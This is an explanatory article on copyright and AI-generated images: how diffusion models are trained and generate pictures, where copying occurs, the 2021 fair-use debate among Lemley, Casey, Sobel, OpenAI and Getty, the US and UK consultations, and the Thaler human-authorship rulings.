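# Copyright and AI-generated images: authorship, public-domain status and infringement

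## How image generators work and what copyright protects

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, or prompt. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E are among the best known. These models raise two sets of copyright questions. The first is whether copyright protects the pictures they produce and, if so, who owns it. The second is about the existing images that developers use to train them, often without permission from the people who made those images. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, updated in November 2026, cites a survey that counts over 150 American lawsuits by copyright owners against AI companies. Most of these lawsuits, which involve text and music as well as images, are about training.

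Whether an AI-generated image has an author, is in the public domain or infringes copyright depends a good deal on who copies what, when they copy it, and how much of the finished image the user's prompt determines.

### Training

Training starts with captioned pictures. A common source is LAION-5B, a dataset from the German non-profit LAION. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe how they built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Many web pages attach a line of "alt text" to an image, which screen readers can read aloud to people who cannot see it. The LAION team collected image addresses with their alt text, downloaded the images, and scored each pair with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text fits a picture. They started with roughly 50 billion images and discarded the poor matches, which left 5.85 billion pairs. Of these pairs,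 2.32 billion had English text.

The published dataset contains links to images, not the images themselves. Each record holds an identifier, the image's web address, alt text, height, width and CLIP score, and two automatic estimates, one for watermarks and one for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. LAION calls its datasets "simply indexes to the internet" in *Questions, answered*. It discarded the photos after scoring them, so anyone who wants to train on them has to download them from the original addresses. After Stanford researchers reported entries pointing to suspected child sexual abuse material, LAION (2024) cleaned the dataset by removing links and issued the new version as Re-LAION-5B.

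For example, an illustrator might paint a heron in a yellow raincoat standing at a bus stop, and put a scan on a portfolio site with the alt text "watercolour of a heron in a yellow raincoat". A LAION-style dataset would list the painting as one row containing the scan's web address and the eight words of alt text, so a developer who wanted to use the painting would have to download the scan.

What happens next depends on the type of model. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, worked out at universities in Munich and Heidelberg. First an encoder compresses the scan into a smaller grid of numbers, the "latent", which keeps what the eye notices and drops fine detail that it does not. The training program then adds random noise to the latent, sometimes a little,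 sometimes so much that nothing of the heron remains recognisable. A neural network receives the noisy latent, the noise level and the caption in numerical form, and computes an estimate of the noise. Because the program added the noise itself, it can compare the estimate with the right answer. The error is

$$\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, y) \rVert^2$$

where ε is the noise that the program added, z_t is the noisy latent at noise level t, y is the encoded caption, and ε_θ is the network's estimate. The θ stands for the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine what it produces. They begin as random values. After each comparison the program shifts them slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and then it does the same with other pictures, many millions of times over.

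A single painting usually has little effect on the result of training. Getty Images, a picture agency, and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, agreed on a technical primer for their trial in London, and Mrs Justice Joanna Smith drew on it in her High Court judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). The program adjusts the weights for a whole batch of images at once, and different images in the batch may require different adjustments. It does not return to the heron until it has processed every other image, unless the dataset holds duplicates of it. The weights change most consistently in response to features that many images share, such as the proportions of a heron's legs or the way watercolour dries at the edges. A network can also memorise an individual picture, chiefly when that picture recurs in the data, and whether the weights then contain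 a copy of it is a contested legal question.

### Generation

To make a picture, the program applies the trained network to pure noise. A text encoder first converts the user's prompt, such as "a heron in a yellow raincoat waiting for the night bus, watercolour", into numbers. The program then fills a latent with random values, and the network uses the prompt to estimate which part of those values is noise. The program removes some of that noise and runs the network again on the result. After enough rounds, often several dozen, a decoder expands the latent into a full-size image. The program needs only the weights, the prompt and the starting noise at this stage, and uses no training pictures.

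One prompt can give many pictures because the starting noise varies. The noise comes from a seed, a number that fixes the random pattern. With the same seed, prompt and settings, the output is identical or practically identical, according to the technical glossary to the High Court of Justice's judgment. With a new seed, the heron may face the other way, stand under a shelter or carry an umbrella that the prompt didn't mention. The prompt narrows the range of likely pictures, and the seed determines which one is produced. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) likewise notes that many different outputs can reasonably match a single prompt. DreamStudio, Stability's web service, returned four pictures at a time unless the user chose another number. The user's words did not determine the differences between those four herons, and much of the argument over whether a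 prompt-writer is an author starts from that fact.

Some image generators don't use diffusion. The first version of DALL·E, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, represented an image as a sequence of tokens and predicted them one after another, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. The difference matters little for copyright, because the developer still needs copies of captioned images and the user still leaves most of the details to the program.

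### What copyright protects

American copyright covers "original works of authorship". The standard for originality is low. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the author must have created the work independently, rather than copying it, and that the work must show at least a little creativity. An alphabetical list of telephone subscribers did not qualify. The illustrator's heron easily does, and would even if it were a bad painting of a hackneyed subject. "Authorship" matters too, because US courts have recognised copyright only in works with a human author. That requirement had seldom caused trouble before image generators.

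Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. Anyone may paint a heron in a raincoat waiting for a bus, but the illustrator owns the particular way this painting expresses that idea, including the tilt of the beak, the arrangement of bird and bench, and the reflections in the puddle. According to the Congressional Research Service, copyright generally protects specific works from copying but does not protect an artist's general aesthetic style, so a user who imitates the illustrator's loose brushwork does not infringe by that alone. An idea gradually becomes expression as detail is added. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1930 that nobody had ever been able to fix the boundary between the two and that nobody ever could, and judges still draw it case by case.

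Within those limits, the owner has the exclusive right to reproduce the work, prepare derivative works (adaptations such as a poster or an animated version), distribute copies, and perform or display the work in public. Anyone who does any of these things without permission infringes the copyright, unless a defence applies. The main American defence in AI cases is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. Courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market.

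To prove infringement, a claimant must show that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. Proving the second element requires showing both that the defendant actually copied the work, often through evidence that they had access to it, and that the result is "substantially similar" to it. Two painters who independently produce nearly identical paintings do not infringe each other's rights. With an AI image, evidence that the developer trained the model on the claimant's picture can establish access. Substantial similarity is harder to determine. Some American courts compare the "total concept and feel" of the two works, and some ask whether an ordinary person would fail to tell them apart.

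Copyright arises when the author fixes the work on paper, on a disk or in some other lasting form, whether or not anyone registers it. But the owner of a US work generally must register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement. This gives the Office unusual influence over AI images, because its examiners see the applications first. Applicants can challenge a refusal in court, so much of the American law on who authors an AI image comes from rejected applications.

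Material that no copyright covers is in the public domain, and anyone may copy it without infringing copyright. This includes work whose protection has expired, which in the United States, by 2026, covers pictures published in 1930 or earlier. It also includes work that never qualified for protection. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) puts purely AI-generated material outside copyright, which would place such a picture in the public domain as soon as it was generated. A picture can be publicly available without being in the public domain; the illustrator's scan is still fully protected even though anyone with a browser can view it. Lee and colleagues note that a training pair can combine a copyrighted image with a caption that is in the public domain.

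### Where copying may occur

Lee and colleagues divide the making of AI works into eight stages, from the original creative works to the adjustments developers make after a system is in use. Different people often act at different stages, and one person's choices may have legal consequences for the others. Someone might copy the illustrator's painting at four points in this process.

Training images must first be collected, and LAION's staff had to download the scan to score it. A professor told the Copyright Office that LAION-5B's developers had never downloaded image files, but the Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) cited LAION's own statements that they had. In the Office's view, deleting the files afterwards makes no difference, because the right of reproduction concerns the making of the copy. The model's developer then downloads the scan again and may crop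 it, convert it or move it between storage systems, making another copy each time. Professional picture libraries are very well suited to this kind of collection, since every photograph on Getty's sites has its own address and an alt-text caption. Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended using LAION-5B only for academic research, but subsets of it were used to train Stable Diffusion, and Stability sold access to that model through DreamStudio.

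Training produces further copies, some very brief. In its defence to Getty's claim, Stability confirmed that the images were stored in Amazon's cloud before training, and that temporary copies appeared in the memory of the graphics processors during each round. A temporary copy counts under the US statute only if it lasts for "more than transitory duration". In 1993 a federal appeals court found that software loaded into a computer's working memory met this test, because it stayed there long enough for a technician to inspect it. In 2008 another appeals court found that a video buffer did not, because it held each fragment for no more than 1.2 seconds. Copies in graphics memory could pass or fail the test, depending on the hardware and the program. The U.S. Copyright Office suspects this may matter little, because training also involves many longer-lived copies.

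The third point is the distribution of the weights. Stability released the weights of Stable Diffusion for public download, and every download copies the file. It also copies the heron painting if the weights still contain the painting's expression. Judges have disagreed on that question.

The last stage is the output, where the user as well as the developer might be liable. If the user's night-bus heron repeats the illustrator's composition closely enough, it may infringe the reproduction right or the right to prepare derivative works, and posting it online may also infringe the right of public display. If the two pictures share only a subject and a garment, the output does not infringe, even though the painting was in the training data.

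A ruling on one of these acts does not settle the rest. The U.S. Copyright Office says fair use must be considered separately for each different use, so a court could rule that the training was fair use but that a particular output infringes. It could also find the outputs lawful but the collection unlawful.

### Who might claim the picture

Three parties could claim rights in the night-bus heron image. The first is the user, who supplied the idea, wrote the prompt, perhaps rewrote it twenty times, and chose one of several results. This takes effort, but copyright protects original expression rather than effort itself, and anyone may use another person's idea for a picture.

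The developer has a different claim. Its engineers designed the network, selected the data and paid for the training, and the picture would not exist without them, but none of them had this heron in mind. Developers have often chosen not to claim rights in the output. In the licence for version 2 of Stable Diffusion, the licensor "claims no rights in the Output You Generate", with some exceptions, and makes users accountable for what they generate. A clause like that keeps the developer from competing with the user for ownership, but it cannot make the user an author or transfer a copyright that never existed.

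The illustrator and everyone else whose work trained the model might claim to own part of the picture, arguing that its raincoat came from their work. That claim faces a serious obstacle because American law treats people as joint authors only if they intended to merge their contributions into a single work, and the illustrator has never heard of the user. An infringement claim is more promising if the illustrator can point to protected expression in the output and not just a shared subject or style.

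It is also possible that nobody owns the copyright in the night-bus heron picture. Even then, it might not be safe to use, because a picture with no copyright of its own can still infringe the illustrator's.

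## The debate as it stood in 2021

Before 2021, most discussion of copyright and AI was about who would own what a machine produced. The Association of American Publishers complained to the US Patent and Trademark Office, in an inquiry that closed in January 2020, that there had been little discussion of how to govern the use of copyrighted works in training. Benjamin Sobel, a researcher at Harvard, had made a similar point in an interview published as *The Dilemma of Fair Use and Expressive Machine Learning* (De Geyter, 2017). He thought the most pressing copyright question concerned AI "readers" rather than AI "authors". The use of copyrighted works in training became a practical question for image models in 2021, because people outside the large laboratories began making pictures with them and collecting the data to train new ones.

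### From DALL·E to Copilot

OpenAI announced DALL·E and CLIP on 5 January 2021. It had trained both on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. DALL·E's images of avocado-shaped armchairs were widely shared. LAION later used CLIP, which matches captions to images, to filter its data. OpenAI did not release the training images or the full DALL·E model, but it published versions of CLIP with their weights, and within weeks hobbyists had worked out how to generate images with it.

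Programmers used CLIP's scores to steer image generators. In January 2021, the programmer Ryan Murdock combined CLIP with an existing generator to make The Big Sleep. In April, Katherine Crowson, an artist and programmer, did the same with VQGAN, a generator from the Heidelberg group that later worked on latent diffusion. Her program starts with random values, which VQGAN turns into a picture. CLIP then scores how well the picture matches a prompt such as "a heron in a yellow raincoat". The program calculates which small changes to the values would raise the score, makes them, and repeats the process several hundred times. Anyone could use it for free in a browser, though objects in the pictures tended to blend into one another.

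When a hobbyist generated a picture from a prompt, the training pictures had already been copied by other people, who did not know what the hobbyist would ask for. Users found that adding "trending on ArtStation" to a prompt often made the picture look more accomplished. ArtStation is a website where professional illustrators show their portfolios.

People outside OpenAI still lacked the data to train their own versions of CLIP or DALL·E. LAION's volunteers set out to supply it and in August 2021 released LAION-400M, which had about as many image-text pairs as OpenAI had used for CLIP. The much larger LAION-5B followed in 2022.

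The most prominent AI copyright dispute of 2021 was about software. On 29 June GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, previewed Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. OpenAI had trained the underlying model on public code, much of it under licences that require users to credit the author or share adaptations on the same terms. Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive, said that training on public data was fair use and that the output belonged to the user. Within days programmers had made Copilot reproduce a famous function from the video game *Quake III Arena*, including the swearing in the original comments. GitHub estimated that about 0.1% of Copilot's suggestions copied code verbatim.

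The Free Software Foundation called Copilot "unacceptable and unjust" and invited papers on the legal questions. Julia Reda, a former member of the European Parliament, disagreed, arguing that machine reading did not infringe, that most of the snippets were too short for copyright to protect, and that free-software advocates would regret asking for stronger copyright. A group of programmers sued over Copilot in November 2022. Illustrators would soon face much the same situation, with a commercial product that was trained on work they had posted publicly and occasionally produced near-copies. But unlike illustration, code is largely functional, and that difference matters a great deal to the main argument for allowing training.

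### The argument that training is lawful

Two Stanford scholars, Lemley and Casey (2020), had set out that argument a year before DALL·E. In *Fair Learning*, which the *Texas Law Review* published in 2021, they argued that courts should let developers train on copyrighted works in most cases. They conceded that training requires copying entire works, and that a copy can infringe even if it never leaves the developer's computers. A developer is liable even if it honestly believed that a dataset's compiler had cleared the rights, because copyright infringement doesn't depend on fault. Developers therefore need a defence, which in the United States means fair use.

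Copyright does not protect the facts and ideas in a work. A person can usually take the ideas from a book by reading it, without copying it. A computer cannot process a picture without making a copy, so an owner who can forbid the copy can also keep the machine from using anything in the picture that copyright does not protect.

American courts had already excused copying of this kind. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade had copied Sega's software to learn how to make its games run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this was fair use. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), the same court excused a search engine for copying a photographer's pictures from the web and displaying them as thumbnails. The thumbnails helped people find information, whereas the photographs were made as art, and the thumbnails were too small to replace the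 originals. The court reached a similar result for Google's image search in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* (2007).

Courts went further in the book cases. Google scanned tens of millions of books without permission, built a searchable database from them, and showed users short "snippets" around their search terms. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that both the search and the snippets were fair use. It had already approved HathiTrust, a library database that told users only where and how often a word appeared. Lawyers call this kind of copying "non-expressive use" because its value doesn't come from the author's expression.

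Lemley and Casey placed most machine learning in this category. A self-driving car's software is trained on photographs to recognize stop signs, and it makes no use of the photographer's choice of light and angle. They proposed that courts presume the purpose of such copying to be fair, even when the works are highly creative or copied whole. They also argued that licensing was unworkable. Most photographs online carry no information about who owns them, and the pictures in a large dataset belong to millions of people, so a right to refuse would in practice stop the use without getting anyone paid. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 for each registered work, so a developer who lost an infringement suit would be exposed to claims of hundreds of billions of dollars.

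The licensing point was weaker than it looked, at least for images. Stock agencies already held rights in very large collections, and OpenAI began licensing images from Shutterstock in 2021, as the companies disclosed in 2022. A developer couldn't license the whole web this way, but a good image model may not need the whole web.

The claim that machine learning systems copy works only to learn from their unprotected parts is harder to defend for image generators. *Fair Learning*, by Lemley and Casey, was the best-known defence of machine learning in the year the debate over image generators began, but it accepted that some systems learn from the creative aspects of a work to produce creative works of their own. Its main example was MuseNet, an OpenAI model that composed music in the style of chosen artists. Lemley and Casey thought such training might still be fair, much as a person may learn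 music by singing other people's songs, but they called it a closer case because the output competes in the original's core market. Their reservation also applies to text-to-image models, which are more like MuseNet than like the self-driving car.

OpenAI made no such reservation. OpenAI's *Comment Regarding Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the same federal inquiry that the publishers had addressed, went through the four fair-use factors:

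- **Purpose.** People made the works for other people to enjoy, while a developer copies them so that a program can learn patterns. OpenAI called this highly transformative.
- **Nature of the work.** This varies from one dataset to another and rarely decides a case.
- **Amount taken.** Developers often copy entire works, but what counts is how much of them the public can then see. More data also makes a better model.
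- **Market effect.** Only machines read the training data, so authors lose no audience through the copying itself.

OpenAI added that training had an even stronger claim to fair use than search engines did, because search leaves individual works as they were while a model produces "entirely novel media". That comparison leaves out the courts' concern with whether a use replaces the original. A thumbnail or a snippet points people to the original and does little to replace it, whereas a customer who can generate a picture of a heron may not buy the illustrator's.

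OpenAI also wrote that well-built systems generally do not reproduce non-trivial, unaltered portions of particular training works, though in 2023 researchers extracted around a hundred near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion. OpenAI expected courts to have little trouble finding that training is fair use. In 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that it was for language models trained on books, but they disagreed about how to assess market harm.

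Not all the precedents helped developers. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the Second Circuit rejected fair use for a service that recorded television broadcasts and let subscribers search and watch clips. A trial court had earlier ruled against Meltwater, a news-monitoring company that copied articles and sent extracts to its clients. Developers could distinguish both cases because the services delivered the original expression to customers, which a trained model usually does not do. But the rulings showed that calling a service a search tool was not enough to establish fair use.

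### What *Google v. Oracle* added

When Lemley and Casey wrote, the Supreme Court had not ruled on transformative use since 1994, and they warned that the doctrine might not survive. On 5 April 2021 the Court decided *Google v. Oracle*. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from Java, a programming language and platform, so that programmers who knew Java could easily write applications for Android phones. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that copyright protected those lines and held, by six votes to two, that Google's copying was fair use.

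AI developers could find much support in the opinion. The Court treated building a new platform as a transformative purpose even though Google had copied the lines exactly, and it told judges to consider the public benefits of the copying as well as the owner's losses. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* (2025), by a law professor at Santa Clara University, later drew on the decision to argue that training serves the further purpose of developing new AI.

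But in *Google v. Oracle* the Supreme Court stressed that the copied code was functional, bound up with uncopyrightable ideas, and further from the core of copyright than most computer programs. A watercolour of a heron is close to that core. In August 2021 the Second Circuit ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation over portraits of the musician Prince and declined to apply the software reasoning to visual art. The Supreme Court affirmed its judgment in 2023. The *Google* decision therefore helped Copilot, which generates code, more directly than DALL·E, which generates images.

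### Sobel's objection

Sobel had argued since 2017 that the cases on non-expressive use would not protect every kind of machine learning, and he restated the argument for the federal inquiry in *Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Sobel 2019). He accepted that training a face-recognition system on photographs was clearly fair use, since nobody authors the shape of a face. He contrasted this with "market-encroaching" uses, in which a developer copies expression for a purpose that threatens the market for that expression.

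Sobel's main visual example was *The Next Rembrandt*, a project begun in 2014 by Microsoft and the bank ING. Engineers analysed 346 Rembrandt paintings and concluded that a typical new one would show a white man aged thirty to forty with facial hair, dark clothes, a collar and a hat, facing right. They trained a model on Rembrandt's geometry, shading and light, and used a 3-D printer to print the resulting portrait in layers of ink. Rembrandt's work is in the public domain, so the project did not infringe copyright. Sobel doubted that the cases on non-expressive use would excuse the same project if it used a living painter's work without permission.

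Defenders of training argued that a model learns only patterns, which nobody owns. A Google lawyer, writing in a personal capacity, had made this argument about a language model that Google researchers trained on BookCorpus, a collection of novels. Sobel pointed out that a Google spokesman had praised the novels for their rich and varied phrasing, and that the researchers said their model captured style. He also noted that copyright can protect some patterns, such as the sequence of events in a play.

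Neither side had the stronger argument about pictures. Much of what an image model learns is style or technique, which copyright does not protect. But the artists' work is valuable to the developer because it is expressive, and the prompt "trending on ArtStation" would have been pointless otherwise. The two sides disagreed about whether fair use should depend on the legal status of what the model retains or on why the developer wanted the pictures, a question the search-engine cases never had to settle.

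Sobel also rejected the comparison with human learning. He argued that a teacher who copies a book to improve their own understanding is doing something useful but must still pay for the book, even if they later write a brilliant article. He relied on *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which the Second Circuit held that an oil company's scientists had infringed by photocopying journal articles for their files. Publishers had set up a system for licensing photocopies, and Texaco's copying cost them that income. Lemley and Casey thought the scientists' copying could plausibly be fair use, because the scientists wanted the data and not the prose. They also objected that the licensing argument is circular, since an owner loses a licence fee only if the law already requires a licence.

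His last argument was about competition. Jukedeck, a start-up, sold computer-composed background music for less than the usual cost of licensing a recording. Sobel predicted that if anyone could train such systems on copyrighted recordings, machine-made music would take over part of the market, even without copying any one song. Stock illustration is an obvious parallel. In 2017, though, Sobel described AI works as novelties rather than compelling substitutes for human ones, and the smeared pictures of early 2021 were not much closer to being substitutes, so the harm was still a forecast. It also goes beyond the usual question under the fourth fair-use factor, whether the copying damages the market for the work that was copied.

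This argument later became known as market dilution. In September 2026, the US government called the theory deeply flawed in a filing in the OpenAI litigation, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026).

Sobel preferred a system that let developers train on copyrighted works and pay for them to a simple ban on training, and he discussed levies as one way to arrange payment. He thought valuable research might stop or move abroad if the courts rejected fair use, but that money would flow from individual authors to powerful companies if they accepted it. In its comment, OpenAI quoted his warning about driving innovation abroad and argued that taxation and redistribution would address the threat to authors' livelihoods better than copyright could.

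### What artists and picture agencies wanted

Few illustrators were protesting about image generators in 2021, when the pictures posed little threat to their income. The large protests on ArtStation came in December 2022. Organisations that represented creators or sold their work had already objected. Getty Images (2020), which had more than 250,000 contributors, told the federal inquiry that image-generating systems could already produce high-quality pictures cheaply and in bulk. The company accepted that some scientific analysis of pictures might need no payment, but it objected to treating training as transformative by default. It also said that fair use should never cover some commercial output, including synthetic pictures, because that output could replace the pictures in the training data.

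Getty Images urged the government to pass new legislation without delay. It wanted anyone claiming copyright in an AI-generated picture to be required to record and disclose the works used in training, because artists could otherwise find it almost impossible to learn whether a developer had copied their work. It also suggested very small payments for each work, perhaps through collecting societies, which license works and share out the fees.

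The company's boldest claim was that an AI-generated picture is a derivative work of every copyrighted picture in the training data. On that view, the night-bus heron would be an adaptation of the illustrator's painting and of millions of unrelated photographs. American law normally requires a derivative work to take protected expression from the original. In 2023 a federal judge dismissed a similar claim about a language model because the authors had not described any output that adapted their books. The request for disclosure is stronger because it doesn't depend on that theory.

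Writers also demanded payment. Mary Rasenberger, who headed the Authors Guild, said at a government conference in January 2019 that AI should be able to learn from existing works but that "it doesn't have to be free". She proposed collective licensing, which copyright law had used before when individual deals cost too much to negotiate.

### The American report of October 2020

These submissions contributed to *Public Views on Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Policy*, a report by the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). The agency advises the government on intellectual property generally, though it does not register copyrights. In October 2019, it had asked the public whether a work made without human expression should qualify for copyright, how much human involvement should be enough, whether existing law could deal with training on copyrighted works, and who should be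 liable if an AI system produced an infringing work. It received 98 responses, including 31 from individuals and 28 from trade associations and advocacy groups.

The vast majority of respondents said that a work with no human author does not and should not qualify for copyright. A minority would have given the copyright to whoever controlled the system or fixed the work in its final form. Many people thought the problem was hypothetical because humans would still choose the data, guide the program and select the results. That left open whether such choices make someone the author of a particular picture, and the agency said only that it would depend on the facts.

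People disagreed much more about training. Most respondents thought fair use was flexible enough that no new legislation was needed, and the USPTO agreed that existing law should be adequate. But people could share that view while expecting opposite outcomes. CCIA and Internet Association, two technology trade groups, wanted the report to state clearly that fair use permits the copying. Engine Advocacy, which speaks for start-ups, acknowledged that gathering unauthorised copies for a dataset could infringe, subject to fair use. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in its *Comment on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation* that the uncertainty hurt small companies most, because firms like Google could afford a long lawsuit. Publishers and authors' groups wanted payment for the copying.

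The agency wrote that copying for machine learning might or might not be fair use, depending on the circumstances, and that no court had yet tested the mass digitisation of works for that purpose.

### The British consultation of October 2021

Since 1988, British copyright law has protected computer-generated works that have no human author for 50 years. It treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation as the author. Since 2014, it has also allowed people with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research, so a company training an image generator to sell could not use that exception.

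On 29 October 2021, the UK Intellectual Property Office opened a consultation on both rules and on patents for inventions devised by AI. The Office asked whether to keep the protection for computer-generated works, abolish it, or replace it with a narrower right. It offered five options for text and data mining, the automated analysis that includes training: leave the law unchanged, encourage better licensing, extend the research exception to commercial research, allow mining for any purpose with an opt-out for owners, or allow it without one. The European Union, Japan and Singapore had already adopted exceptions of differing breadth, and the British government worried about losing AI research to them.

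The consultation drew 88 responses before it closed in January 2022. Most of those on computer-generated works favoured keeping the existing rule, and the government found no evidence that the rule was doing harm. On data mining, copyright owners generally opposed a wider exception and said licences were available, while technology companies and research organisations wanted more freedom. In June 2022 the government chose the broadest exception, with no opt-out, but it abandoned the plan early in 2023 after protests from the creative industries.

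### What no court had decided

At the end of 2021, no court had ruled on whether a developer may copy images to train an image generator. The image-search cases involved copying on a comparable scale, but the search engines did not produce new images. The closest pending American case, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, was about copying legal summaries to build a research tool.

By 2021, no court had said whether the weights of an image model could themselves be an infringing copy. Sobel had described an early example, a model that a student trained in 2016 on every frame of *Blade Runner* until it could reproduce a blurry version of the whole film. Sobel thought it plausible to call that model a copy or a derivative work, much like a videotape. Warner Brothers had the reconstruction taken down from Vimeo but allowed it back after press coverage, so no judge considered the question. A model trained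 on hundreds of millions of different pictures is harder to call a copy, because it reproduces very few of them.

Liability for individual pictures was just as unsettled. The USPTO thought the owner of an AI system might be liable for infringing directly, for contributing to someone else's infringement, or for failing to supervise infringement they profited from, but it could cite no case in which a judge had applied those rules to an image model. CLIP-guided generators made liability harder to assign because one group had trained the generator, another had trained CLIP, a hobbyist had written the program that joined them, and someone else had typed the prompt.

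American courts also had not decided whether that fourth person could be an author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, was still asking the Copyright Office to register a picture that he said a machine had made on its own, but he did not claim in his application that a human had contributed anything creative.

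## Can a machine be an author?

American copyright protects only what a person created. This human authorship requirement is separate from originality. A picture might look as inventive as any painting and still fail the requirement because no person made it. It is also separate from ownership. An employer may own the copyright in an employee's drawing, and a collector may buy a copyright from an artist, but in both cases the work must qualify for copyright.

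Stephen Thaler's application, still pending at the end of 2021, tested the human authorship requirement almost on its own, because neither the Copyright Office nor the courts based their refusal on a lack of creativity in his picture.

### The application and the refusals

*A Recent Entrance to Paradise* shows train tracks running into an opening among green and purple plants. Thaler's lawyer, Ryan Abbott, applied to register it on 3 November 2018. The application form, included in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice of Filing Administrative Record* (2022), gives 2012 as the year of completion, so the picture is older than DALL·E and the other text-to-image models. The form lists Thaler's AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as the author and the United States as its domicile. Thaler appears only as the claimant, on the ground of "Ownership of the machine". The application also included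 a request that the Office treat the picture as a work made for hire, the category in which an employer counts as the author of what an employee makes.

An examiner refused the application in August 2019 because the picture had no human author. Abbott asked the Office to reconsider. He agreed that the picture "lacks traditional human authorship", but argued that requiring a human author had no basis in the statute and was unconstitutional. The Office refused again in March 2020, noting that he had offered no evidence of creative input from a person.

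The Office's Review Board, its last level of appeal, issued the final refusal on 14 February 2022. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Copyright in AI-Created Works, Says Copyright Office*, the Board said Thaler had to either show human authorship or persuade it to abandon a century of case law, and had done neither. It did not decide how much human involvement would have been enough, because he had not claimed any.

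Thaler sued Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, that June. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2023), decided on 18 August, Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against him. Howell called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". She accepted that copyright had adapted to new technology, as when the Supreme Court upheld protection for photographs in *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), but she found no case that had protected a work made without any human involvement. She also relied on the previous copyright statute, from 1909, which let a "person" secure copyright, and on a congressional report indicating that the 1976 Act would keep the old standard of authorship. The word "person" is weaker evidence than it looks, since the law often counts companies as persons.

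In court, Thaler changed his account and said that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI". Howell refused to consider this because a court reviewing an agency's decision works from the facts the agency had. Thaler had told the Office in his application and in both requests for reconsideration that the machine had worked autonomously.

### The argument from the statute

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* on 18 March 2025. Judge Patricia Millett wrote for all three judges. The Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author", so she looked at how the rest of the Act uses the word and how it deals with machines.

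| Subject | What the Act provides | Why a machine does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists | A machine cannot own property |
| Lifespan | Protection usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years | A machine does not live or die |
| Heirs | When an author dies, the right to end an earlier transfer of the copyright passes to the surviving spouse, children or grandchildren | A machine has no family |
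| Signature | The owner must sign a document to transfer the copyright | A machine has no signature and no legal capacity to give one |
| Nationality | An unpublished work qualifies whatever the author's nationality or domicile | A machine has neither |
| Intention | Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions | A machine has no mind and intends nothing |
| Machines | Computers and other devices appear as things that people own, use and repair | A machine would be both the author and the author's tool |

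Some of these points are weak on their own. The nationality provision makes nationality irrelevant, and many human authors have no children. Millett acknowledged that married women in the nineteenth century wrote books protected by copyright, although the law barred them from owning the copyrights. She therefore did not treat any single provision as a condition of authorship. She argued that the Act as a whole makes sense if authors are people, since it refers to an author's widow and nationality, which a machine does not have.

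Millett also argued that the meaning of "author" was already settled when Congress passed the Act. In 1966 the Copyright Office had told Congress that the crucial question about computer-made works was whether a human was basically the author and the computer merely an instrument. The Office's 1973 manual required works to have a human origin. In 1974 Congress set up CONTU, a commission on copyright and new technology, which concluded in 1978 that computers contribute no authorship to the works people make with them.

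CONTU's report is only indirect evidence of what Congress meant, since it came two years after the Act. It described the computer as an "inert instrument" that does only what a person directs. Thaler objected in his original complaint, reprinted in *Appellant's Appendix* (Thaler, 2024), that CONTU had assumed no machine could create autonomously. The description also fits image generators poorly. The argument from the Act's wording holds up better, because most of it depends on the legal status of machines rather than on what they can do.

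### Thaler's replies

Thaler's best argument was that courts have accepted companies as authors for over a century, even though a company, like a machine, has no children or natural lifespan. The Act provides that the employer "is considered the author" of a work made for hire. In his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, filed with the Supreme Court in October 2025, Thaler pointed out that Congress had written special rules for these works. Their copyright lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first. The right to end an earlier transfer, which exists largely to benefit an author's family, does not apply to them. Thaler concluded that Congress had planned for authors who were not human.

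The D.C. Circuit had answered the point about companies by relying on the word "considered". A human employee creates the work, and the law immediately passes authorship to the employer. Millett wrote that if Congress had thought the employer really was the author, it would have used "are" instead of "are considered".

According to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*, Thaler found a counterexample in the Act's definition of a "United States work", which mentions authors that are legal entities with headquarters in the United States. So Congress sometimes used "author" by itself for a company. But the example doesn't show that a machine can be an author, because a company becomes an author through the work of its human employees or contractors.

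He also argued that the Creativity Machine was his employee, at least for copyright purposes, since he had total control over it. The Review Board replied that employment and commissions both depend on contracts, and a machine cannot make a contract. The D.C. Circuit gave the more basic reason that a work made for hire must still be a "work of authorship", so a human has to create it.

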